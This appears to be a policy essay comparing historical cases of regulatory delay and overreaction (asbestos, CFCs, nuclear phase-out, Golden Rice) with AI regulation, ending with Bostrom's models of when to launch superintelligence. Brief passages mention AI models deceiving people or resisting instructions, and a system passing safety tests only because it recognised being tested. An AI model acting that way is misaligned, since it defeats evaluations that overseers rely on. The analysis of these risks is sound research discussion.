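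Around 2000, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos was causing about 3,000 cancer deaths a year in Britain. They expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. The cost of 400,000 deaths would be €400 billion at €1 million per death, or about $2.6 trillion at the usual American value of a statistical life.

They also cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands of what would have happened if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The country expected 52,600 victims by 2030 and costs of 67 billion guilders for compensation and buildings. The earlier ban would have avoided about 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace campaigns against such hazards, so the estimated benefits may be too high.

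The break-even formula, K/(eL), shows how strong the case for an earlier asbestos ban was. Suppose that switching to other materials in 1965 would have cost 4 billion guilders, an invented figure. Since eL was 41 billion, the ban would have been worthwhile if the danger was more than about 10% likely, even without putting any value on the victims' lives. Experts were nearly certain of the danger by then. Waiting also reduced e, the fraction of the loss that a ban could avert, because people who had already inhaled the fibres would go on falling ill for decades.

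### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed very safe because they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they could drift into the upper atmosphere before breaking down. There they would destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

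Nobody had yet observed such damage. Richard Scorer, a British scientist who sided with the industry, said in 1975 that scientists had only "a number of theories". The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. They agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs over about a decade, and later agreed to stop producing them.

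IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) calls the Montreal Protocol a "spectacular" use of the precautionary principle. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Both are partly right, because governments acted without full proof but took 13 years to do so, and by then they had evidence of an ozone hole. Mégie (2006) concluded that earlier and stricter rules would have prevented the problem or shortened it at a fairly modest extra cost.

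Andersen and Clubb cite estimates that the damage already done to the ozone layer will cause about 14,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in north-western Europe by 2050. The 1987 Montreal Protocol will prevent another 47,000 cases a year there, about 500 of them fatal. The United Nations estimated that the treaty had prevented more than 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts worldwide. The figures for prevented cases compare the treaty with a world in which governments never acted. If governments would otherwise have agreed a treaty ten years later, the benefit of acting in 1987 was smaller.

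Restricting CFCs turned out cheaper than officials had expected. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC production would cost about $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected to eliminate CFCs for about a third less per kilogram, because companies had found substitutes sooner than it had predicted. The 1993 figure was still a forecast, but it drew on several years of experience.

CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty slowed global warming. Andersen and Clubb estimate that over two decades it prevented emissions equivalent to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a benefit valued at €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne. Their estimate assumes that CFC production would otherwise have kept growing by 3% a year. Few people supported the treaty because it would slow warming, and a 1987 estimate of its benefits would probably have left out that effect.

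### Why action came late

| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First credible warning** | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 |
| **First lasting legal limits** | 1973 (United States) | 1931 (Britain) | 1977 (United States) |
| **When harm appears** | Gradually, often without symptoms | 10 to 40 years after exposure | Skin cancers peak about 60 years after exposure |
| **Early substitute** | Alcohol blends | Mineral wool, for insulation | Other propellants for sprays |

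The long delay before asbestos diseases appeared made it easy to dismiss the evidence. Factories were becoming less dusty, so when workers fell ill, managers could blame the worse conditions of 20 years earlier. Nobody could prove that the new conditions were dangerous until another 20 years had passed, and by then factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe managers and workers pointing to healthy pensioners at company parties as proof of safety, which overlooked the people who had died of asbestos disease.

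The people who gained from delay were much better organised than the people it harmed. The asbestos company Turner Brothers made an annual profit of almost £9 million in 1965, but its compensation for a widow could be as little as £1 a week. Families, the health service and insurers bore most of the cost of asbestos disease. A parent whose child had lost a few IQ points had no way to know that leaded petrol was responsible, and so had no reason to hire a lawyer.

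The people harmed by leaded petrol had to prove that it was dangerous, while Ethyl and General Motors paid for the research that might have proved it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe".

Investment made companies less willing to change course. In 1921 Midgley praised alcohol as a fuel with "tremendous advantages". By 1925, after General Motors had invested in lead, he and his boss were denying that any alternative existed. Needleman recalls a DuPont employee telling him, over dinner and a good deal of wine, that the company wouldn't spend $100 million developing a safer additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. This is only one man's memory, but it fits the company's behaviour. The public invested in asbestos too, by putting it in buildings from which somebody would later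 have to remove it.

But companies don't always oppose restrictions. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it wanted lead out of petrol to protect its catalytic converters. Chemical companies could hope to replace lost CFC sales with substitutes. Governments found it easier to act once a large industry no longer needed the dangerous product.

### Would AI's harms stay hidden as long?

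Some harms from AI would appear much faster than those from asbestos. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the bank may find out within days. The developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, at least if it hasn't published the weights. Unlike the asbestos inspectors, a government that wrongly permits such a model has a good chance of learning about its mistake in time to reduce the damage.

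A biased hiring program is more like leaded petrol, since it may slightly reduce the chances of millions of applicants who never find out. If nearly every employer used similar software, researchers could also run into Kehoe's problem, because there would be few unaffected applicants to compare with the rest.

Fast-changing products can also produce a latency lacuna. By the time researchers have documented a fault in an AI model, the developer may have replaced the model and can say that the new version is safer. Sometimes this will be true. But while asbestos factories were getting less dusty, new AI models are usually more capable than old ones, so evidence from an old model may understate the danger of a new one.

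Loss of control over AI most resembles the ozone problem in 1974, when scientists had a theory of worldwide harm but hadn't yet observed it. The comparison doesn't show that the danger is equally likely. Molina and Rowland's theory rested on chemical reactions that other scientists could measure in a laboratory. Researchers can test whether AI models deceive people or resist instructions, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often such behavior would end in catastrophe.

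A bigger difference is that leaded fuel and CFC sprays had substitutes. Drivers could have used alcohol blends instead of leaded fuel, and people could buy deodorant in a stick instead of a spray. Nothing else does everything that a general-purpose AI model does, so banning the most capable models could cost far more than banning CFCs in spray cans. Narrower restrictions may be closer to the historical cases. For example, a laboratory could do most of its work with a model that lacks detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

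The effect of investment probably carries over to AI, which becomes more expensive to withdraw as companies build more data centres and their customers reorganise around it. Developers also hold much of the evidence about their own models, as Ethyl did about lead. Some AI executives have warned about their products far more openly than Ethyl's managers did, even as their companies lobby over the rules, but governments can't count on those warnings continuing. A government that permits a system with uncertain risks can pay for the kind of independent follow-up research that the 1926 committee asked for and never got.

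## How often, and at what cost, have regulators been too cautious?

While *Late lessons from early warnings* was being compiled from cases of underreaction, critics of regulation were publishing lists of what they considered false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 of these alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were genuine. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the second volume of *Late lessons*, gives the full list and a longer account of the work.

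### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The researchers searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few works, including one by Wildavsky.

A case had to pass two tests to count as a false positive. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given scientists "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, the researchers turned first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then to national agencies, and then to published studies. They sorted the cases as follows:

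| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk**: the activity could do harm | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **"The jury is still out"**: the evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **Unregulated alarm**: people worried, but no regulator acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| **Too narrow a definition of risk**: the critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
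| **Risk-risk trade-off**: reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False positive** | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the critics' examples, including the destruction of the ozone layer and acid rain, were serious hazards. An American government research programme found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude forests. The vaccine scare did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. But health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so the scare is evidence of overreaction by the public rather than by regulators.

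The critics chose these examples themselves, and nearly a third involved a real danger. That is a good reason to check any story about a foolish regulator before relying on it.

### The four that survived

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner point out that nobody in 1977 could have known that the rats were a special case. That the label proved unnecessary doesn't make it a bad decision. It cost little, and shoppers willing to take the risk could still buy saccharin.

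The swine flu campaign of 1976 was a more expensive mistake. In January a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey army base, killing one. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign. They stopped it because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths. The flu never came back. Governments spent roughly $225 million, including the cost of lawsuits.

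Ford's decision looks better when judged on what he knew. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have averted half of such a loss, the planned $135 million campaign would have broken even at about a 7% chance of a pandemic (135 / (0.5 × 3,900)). Even at the final cost, the break-even chance would have been about 12%. Experts knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. Officials are easier to criticise for how they handled the alternatives. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the flu spread. The committee never properly discussed the idea, though some members privately thought distribution would take too long.

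Another false alarm came in 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest. The disease returned but did much less damage than it had in 1970.

The last case is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no more foods until the 1980s, after a WHO review found the method safe for consumers. The Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be worth 2.2 to 2.8 times its cost.

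Vaccinating people and planting corn do not restrict a product, so only two of the 88 cases, saccharin and irradiation, were needless restrictions of the kind that critics of AI regulation fear.

### DDT and malaria

Perhaps the most serious accusation on the list concerns the insecticide DDT, which kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Critics say that an environmentalist campaign led to a ban, and that malaria then returned and killed millions of people. One of them, Roger Bate, titled a 2001 speech *How Precaution Kills*.

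The United States had already eliminated malaria within its borders when it banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The ban made an exception for public health and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts DDT internationally, also allows its use against disease. The US ban came too late to explain why the WHO gave up its plan to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1969. One difficulty with that plan was that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, partly because farmers had sprayed so much of it on crops. Restricting its use on farms may even have helped keep DDT effective against malaria.

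South Africa's experience with DDT makes a more modest version of the accusation harder to dismiss. The country stopped spraying houses with DDT in 1996 and switched to other insecticides, but one local mosquito species proved resistant to them. By 2000 malaria cases were several times higher, and the government brought DDT back. Cases then fell sharply, though better drugs arrived at about the same time.

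Hansen and Tickner reasonably count DDT among the real risks, but that doesn't settle whether a particular restriction was wise. DDT can harm wildlife when farmers spray it on fields and still save more lives than it endangers when health workers spray it on bedroom walls.

### Closing nuclear power stations

Better evidence of costly caution comes from nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a major accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Germany, which had 17 reactors, closed eight that year and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

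To estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, the three economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and the output of power stations. They used it to predict what each station would have generated with and without the closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of this, and most of the rest came from imports, gas and lignite, a soft brown coal.

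The economists then estimated how many deaths burning the replacement fuel had caused. They calculated how much extra fuel each station burned, and used its past emissions to estimate the extra sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot. Using earlier research on the health effects of about 400 European coal plants, they estimated that this pollution caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. They valued these at $7.9 million each, or $8.7 billion in total. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and more expensive generation $1.6 billion. They valued the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion, which left a net cost of about $12 billion a year.

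The number of deaths is an estimate that depends on the method used. The economists also made an estimate using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This gave $4.3 billion a year, equivalent to about 540 deaths. They prefer the higher figure, partly because it better accounts for how far pollution travels.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha later lowered their estimate of the total cost to €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the 2022 journal version of *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that this version uses data up to 2019, and that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

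The risk of an accident seems too small to have justified the closures. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that Germany would otherwise have kept its reactors for another ten years, which puts the cost of the phase-out at about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The highest estimates for the Fukushima accident are about $750 billion, so closing the reactors would break even if Germany otherwise had a 33% chance of an accident on that scale. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of those reactors, so its own chance over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the bottom of the revised range, that chance would have to be about 9% for the closures to break even.

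This reasoning assumes an accident would cost no more than Fukushima did, so it is open to the objection Weitzman raised about climate change. But with a 1% chance of an accident, the phase-out would pay for itself only if the accident cost at least $25 trillion, more than six times Germany's GDP in 2017. On these figures, the closures were a large overreaction.

Campaigners give higher estimates of the deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out. An earlier version of that report assumed that coal had replaced 98% of the lost electricity, far more than Jarvis and colleagues found, so its estimates are probably too high.

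Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and imported fossil fuels to replace them. These cost more than running the reactors, so electricity prices rose and people used less energy. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines deaths from the higher prices, not from pollution. The price rise came from the accident rather than from a change in demand, so it could be treated somewhat like an experiment. The paper finds that higher prices increased deaths in very cold weather, and estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

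The shutdown should be judged by how many people a second accident might have killed, multiplied by its probability. Deaths from the first accident are the wrong comparison, because stopping the other reactors could not have prevented them. After an earthquake had exposed a weakness in one power station, it was reasonable to inspect the others, even if keeping them all closed for years was not. However, the estimate covers only deaths from higher prices, so any deaths from burning more coal, oil and gas would add to the total.

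Both studies show that the harm a restriction does depends heavily on what people do instead. If a city bans self-driving taxis, for example, most passengers will still travel, and some will ride with tired or drunk drivers. A regulator who counts only the crashes the ban prevents will overestimate how much it improves safety.

### Golden Rice

Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 1999 scientists developed a prototype of Golden Rice, which is genetically modified so that its grain produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India lost 1.4 million life-years in a decade because it didn't grow the crop. The figure includes years of illness, weighted by severity, as well as years lost to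 early death.

One estimate of the losses from delaying Golden Rice in India starts from earlier research, which found that India loses about 2.3 million life-years a year to vitamin A deficiency. In that research's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them, or 9%. Ten years of delay therefore lost about 2 million life-years, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3% a year. The estimate uses a value of only $500 per life-year, which makes the loss about $700 million, and a higher value would make it much larger.

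Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much harm India's government would have had to expect from the rice to justify the delay. Introducing it at once was worth $2.76 billion, minus the expected harm. If the government waited, they assumed a 50% chance that its fears would prove groundless, after about ten years on average. The wait would also reduce the present value of the benefits by 23%. Waiting was therefore worth 0.5 × 0.77 × $2.76 billion, or about $1.1 billion. It was the better choice only if the expected harm exceeded the difference of about $1.7 billion, which is 85 times what it would have cost to introduce the rice. In their model, however, harm includes anything officials wanted to avoid, such as losing an election, so the figure doesn't show that anybody thought the rice was that dangerous.

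The weakest assumption is that farmers could have planted Golden Rice in 2002. Critics pointed out that it still wasn't on the market more than a decade later. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected it by 2002, and that regulation had itself slowed progress. Because regulators approve each genetic modification separately, breeders had to choose one version and cross it into local varieties, although developing several at once would have been faster.

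This is a reasonable answer, but breeders can be too optimistic about when a crop will be ready, even without regulatory delays. If the rice would have been ready in 2008, the delay up to 2012 was four years instead of ten, and the loss before discounting falls from about 2 million life-years to about 800,000. That is still a very large loss from restricting a crop that has not been shown to harm health.

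Critics also argued that there were other ways to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives worked everywhere. But they note that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, even though supplements and fortified food have been available for years.

The Philippines went further than India. The government allowed commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021, according to the Philippine Rice Research Institute, which developed the local version. On April 17, 2024, the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace and a farmers' group. *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops* reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports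 that the order also covered field testing and was to last until all safety, health and legal issues had been addressed. The ban on field testing makes that condition hard for the developer to meet, since it's hard to settle questions about a crop's effects without growing it.

PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The court was still reviewing the case on December 1, 2025, according to an American government report cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

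The ruling is much closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration. The Court of Appeals treated a lack of certainty as enough reason to stop a crop, and the same reasoning would justify stopping almost any new product.

### Why only four cases survived

None of these expensive cases counts toward the total of four. Hansen and Tickner list nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk", because reactors can have accidents and produce dangerous waste. They list genetically modified organisms under "the jury is still out". They define a false positive by whether the suspected danger was real, not by whether the restriction was worth its cost. Arsenic is poisonous, so even a very wasteful limit on it could not be a false positive.

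They also exclude risk-risk trade-offs, which they consider a different problem from excessive precaution. In their example, regulators handled the trade-off well. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. American officials allowed nitrites but required manufacturers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. The average amount left in the meat later fell by four fifths, and the protection against botulism didn't weaken. But some trade-offs turn out badly, and a restriction that creates a larger danger than it removes is an overreaction. Sunstein's main complaint about precaution was that it creates new risks, so a count that leaves out such cases can't be used to rebut it.

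The strict standard of proof also lowers the count of false positives. Showing with high confidence that something is harmless can take decades. At the time of the review, the WHO's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Until a product is shown to be harmless, a needless restriction on it remains among the 32 undecided cases. If regulators had restricted the product in all 32 cases and a quarter of the products were harmless, the count would triple from four to twelve. A fair comparison would also have to apply an equally strict test to alleged underreactions.

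The researchers weren't neutral. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives was not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, and the 2013 chapter suggests that some companies deliberately spread doubt about real hazards. This doesn't make their work wrong, and they published every classification so that others could check it. They also admitted that different researchers might sort the cases differently. Their review is a convincing reply to the critics who compiled the lists, but much weaker evidence that overreaction is rare.

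The critics' lists were also incomplete, because they could only include products that somebody had heard of. Critics knew about Golden Rice because scientists had already developed it, but they would have no way to list a crop that a company decided not to work on because of strict rules. Peltzman could estimate how many drugs were missing after the 1962 law only because he had years of data from before it.

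### Why neither list shows the true rate

Hansen and Tickner write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The evidence can't support this comparison, because neither the 88 alleged false alarms nor the European Environment Agency's histories are a representative sample of regulators' decisions. The alleged false alarms came from people complaining about regulation.

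Suppose regulators consider 1,000 products, restrict 200 and permit 800. Forty of the restrictions are needless, and 40 of the permitted products are harmful. The harmful products make people ill, which attracts doctors, journalists and lawyers, and historians eventually identify 30 of them. The needless restrictions leave little evidence, and historians identify four. Anyone who compared the two lists would think that underreaction was more than seven times as common as overreaction, although both were equally common. The lists would also not show that the regulators were wrong in 20% of their restrictions but only 5% of their permissions.

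The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A company that loses a profitable product to a needless ban knows what happened and can afford to publicise it, while people harmed by a product such as leaded petrol may never learn that it harmed them.

To measure the true rates, researchers would have to start with a set of decisions rather than known mistakes. They could take every chemical an agency considered in a particular year, restricted or not, and follow what happened over the next few decades. Drug approval comes closest because regulators keep a record of applications, but even there nobody can list the drugs that companies never tried to develop.

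Even if we knew the rates, we wouldn't know which kind of mistake had done more harm. The saccharin label and the German phase-out would each count as one overreaction, although the label cost very little and the phase-out cost billions of euros a year.

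## What would be lost by slowing AI more than necessary?

Nobody has a record for AI like the one Peltzman used to count missing drugs. Estimates of what would be lost in a slowdown come from tests of current systems and from calculations about what much more capable systems might do.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, has several AI models propose diagnoses and check each other's reasoning. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

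*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a test built from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. A language model held each patient's file and released a finding only when the doctor or AI being tested asked for it. The doctor or AI chose the questions and tests, and decided when to make a diagnosis.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) complained in *AI vs doctors* that the earlier version had compared the AI with only 21 generalists, who couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Those doctors scored 20%. References seem to help, since the 2026 figure for doctors without them was 22%, but they don't close the gap with the AI. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports another criticism, that hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or a team.

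A benchmark result alone also doesn't show how many lives an AI would save. Suppose 1,000 patients have illnesses as hard to identify as those in the test. At the rates Microsoft reported, general physicians would diagnose 360 of them correctly and the AI 830, a difference of 470. If specialists would have correctly diagnosed half of those 470 anyway, the AI gives 235 more patients a correct diagnosis. If half of those patients have a treatable disease, and treatment saves one in ten, the AI saves about 12 lives. Only the diagnosis rates for general physicians and the AI come from the study. The other figures are invented, and researchers would need to measure the real ones to estimate how many lives the AI would save.

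Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, so they can't be used to measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to find out.

AI has also made some software safer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many programs share. A proof covers every input up to a set size, whereas an ordinary test tries only some inputs and looks for a crash. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

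The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They don't cover a program that uses a library in a way the test programs don't.

MAI-DxO and Claude's proofs already exist and would remain available during a pause on more capable models, so neither result directly shows what would be lost in a slowdown. Hospitals could test MAI-DxO on real patients during the pause. People would lose the improvements from later models for as long as those models were delayed. Someone who argues against a pause by listing what AI can do today is mostly counting benefits that the pause wouldn't affect.

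### Bostrom's surgery argument

The largest estimated losses from delay concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a *person-affecting* view, which in the paper means counting only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die fairly soon without it. He prefers this to critics' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because somebody who declines to play roulette is safe.

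His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

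(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97%.

The threshold is this high because 1,400 is so much larger than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, though his initial model treats it as a fair bet. Later versions of the model give less weight to each additional year of life, which makes somewhat longer waits worthwhile.

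### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 5% a year, r is about 0.051 and the answer is 32%. Somebody who starts with a 50% risk should therefore wait about 8.8 years. The formula gives these waits for other cases:

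| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. Waits also get longer if people care less about the distant future. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year extends the 8.8-year wait to about 15 years.

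Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study, and slow down again after they solve the easier problems. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Amodei gave a similar reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. But Bostrom's advice assumes a finished system can do little harm before its release, which is doubtful if a loss of control could begin inside the developer's own laboratory.

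Test results can shorten or lengthen a pause. In one version of the model, the new system's risk is unknown but could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. After one pass the average risk falls to about 20%, and after one failure it rises to about 80%. A developer who acts on these results will do better than one who fixes the length of the pause in advance. But the results would be much less informative if the system behaved well only because it recognised the test.

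The best date also varies from person to person. Under the same rule, with the risk falling by 5% a year, someone with a 1% chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk is down to 15%. Someone with a 6% chance, typical of Americans in their early eighties, should want one once it is down to 53%. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should wait less.

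None of these dates accounts for the ways a pause could go wrong. Bostrom warns that if a pause came too early, people could decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could fail but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than evidence that it would fail.

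### The cost of a one-year delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that superintelligence would end all death, and that a restriction postpones it by one year. If we count only people alive today and treat every death as equally bad, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 0.76 percentage points. If the chance is 10%, the delay must remove about a thirteenth of it. If the chance is 0.5%, even a delay that eliminated the danger would allow more deaths than it prevented.

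A year's delay would lose 62 million lives only if AI would otherwise prevent every death, including those from accidents and murder. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lose 6.2 million lives, and it would have to cut the risk by only 0.076 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

Clinical trials may reduce the cost further, but only in some circumstances. If every new treatment needs ten years of trials, a treatment that AI discovers a year later still reaches patients a year later, so the delay costs about as much as before. It costs less if trials are the bottleneck. Suppose hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test. Extra discoveries would then just join the queue, and a one-year delay to AI might postpone cures by only three months:

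| What the one-year delay does | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the end of all deaths by a year | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| Postpones the prevention of a tenth of deaths by a year | 6.2 million | 0.076 points |
| Postpones the prevention of a tenth of deaths by three months | 1.6 million | 0.019 points |

The figures would be even lower if cures added only a few years to most lives. For example, if each person saved lived ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the last figure would fall by three quarters, to about 0.005 points.

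Bostrom expects that AI just short of superintelligence would not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments would need trials and take time to supply worldwide. But in his main model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives.

His waiting times also rest on a death rate that is too high for the near future. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. During the 8.8-year wait, about 20% of them die in his model, but the true figure would be about 7%. Waiting therefore does much less harm than he assumes, at least for the first decade. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait under his formula would be about 28 years instead of 8.8. Given his other assumptions, the right answer is somewhere in between,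 because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged.

### Consent and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a patient can withhold before surgery. He accepts that requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in order to live to 1,000.

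Häggström is right that a government shouldn't impose a large risk of death on people for a benefit they don't want. But a pause also imposes a delay on people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would rather take the risk. Requiring majority consent is reasonable for a launch that could kill everyone, but less clearly so for each new model leading up to it. The requirement also doesn't settle what to do while people disagree.

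His other main objection is that the calculation ignores future generations. In Bostrom's model, a 30% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 30% of people. But the survivors in the second case could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should consider the first case worse. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years in the case that recommended 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

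Bostrom himself made the classic argument for this kind of patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if future people count as much as present ones, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years by avoiding extinction, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years to its expected future, far more than a decade's delay would take away.

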